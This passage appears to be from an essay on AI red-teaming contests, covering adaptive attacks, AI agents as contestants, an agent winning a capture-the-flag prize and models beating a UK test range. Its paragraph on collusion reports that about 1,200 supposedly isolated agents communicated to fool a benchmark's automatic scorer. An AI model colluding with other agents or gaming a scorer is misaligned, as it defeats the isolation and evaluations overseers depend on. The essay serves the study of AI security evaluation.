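Contest participants can adapt their attacks to a system's defences. A Gray Swan speaker argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests can create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise says competitions give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real attackers.

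### When AI agents enter

Contestants can now have AI agents do much of the attacking. Gray Swan requires a person to drive each agent and bans people who ignore an agent that misbehaves. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. AI helpers could bring some of the others back, but they also favour contestants who can afford to run many of them. If two contestants use the same agent and one has ten times the computing power, that contestant will break a target first about ten times out of 11.

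In 2025 an AI agent won a $50,000 top prize by solving 41 of 45 puzzles at a capture-the-flag contest, where competitors break into practice systems to find hidden text. Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel (2025) concluded in *Cybersecurity AI* that such contests no longer identify the best people. They were describing their own project's agent, but later results support their conclusion. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models have beaten the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built.

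Agents can also collude. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and worked together on ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer. A contest's ban on sharing solutions therefore has to cover contestants' agents as well as the contestants themselves.

A sponsor can run the same agent before the contest, as with scans for software bugs, and pay outsiders only for methods the agent missed. It could offer a separate prize for the best attacking agent, including the instructions its owner gave it. A laboratory that fixes the flaws behind 1,000 attacks has little further use for those attacks, but it could run the winning agent again on its next model.
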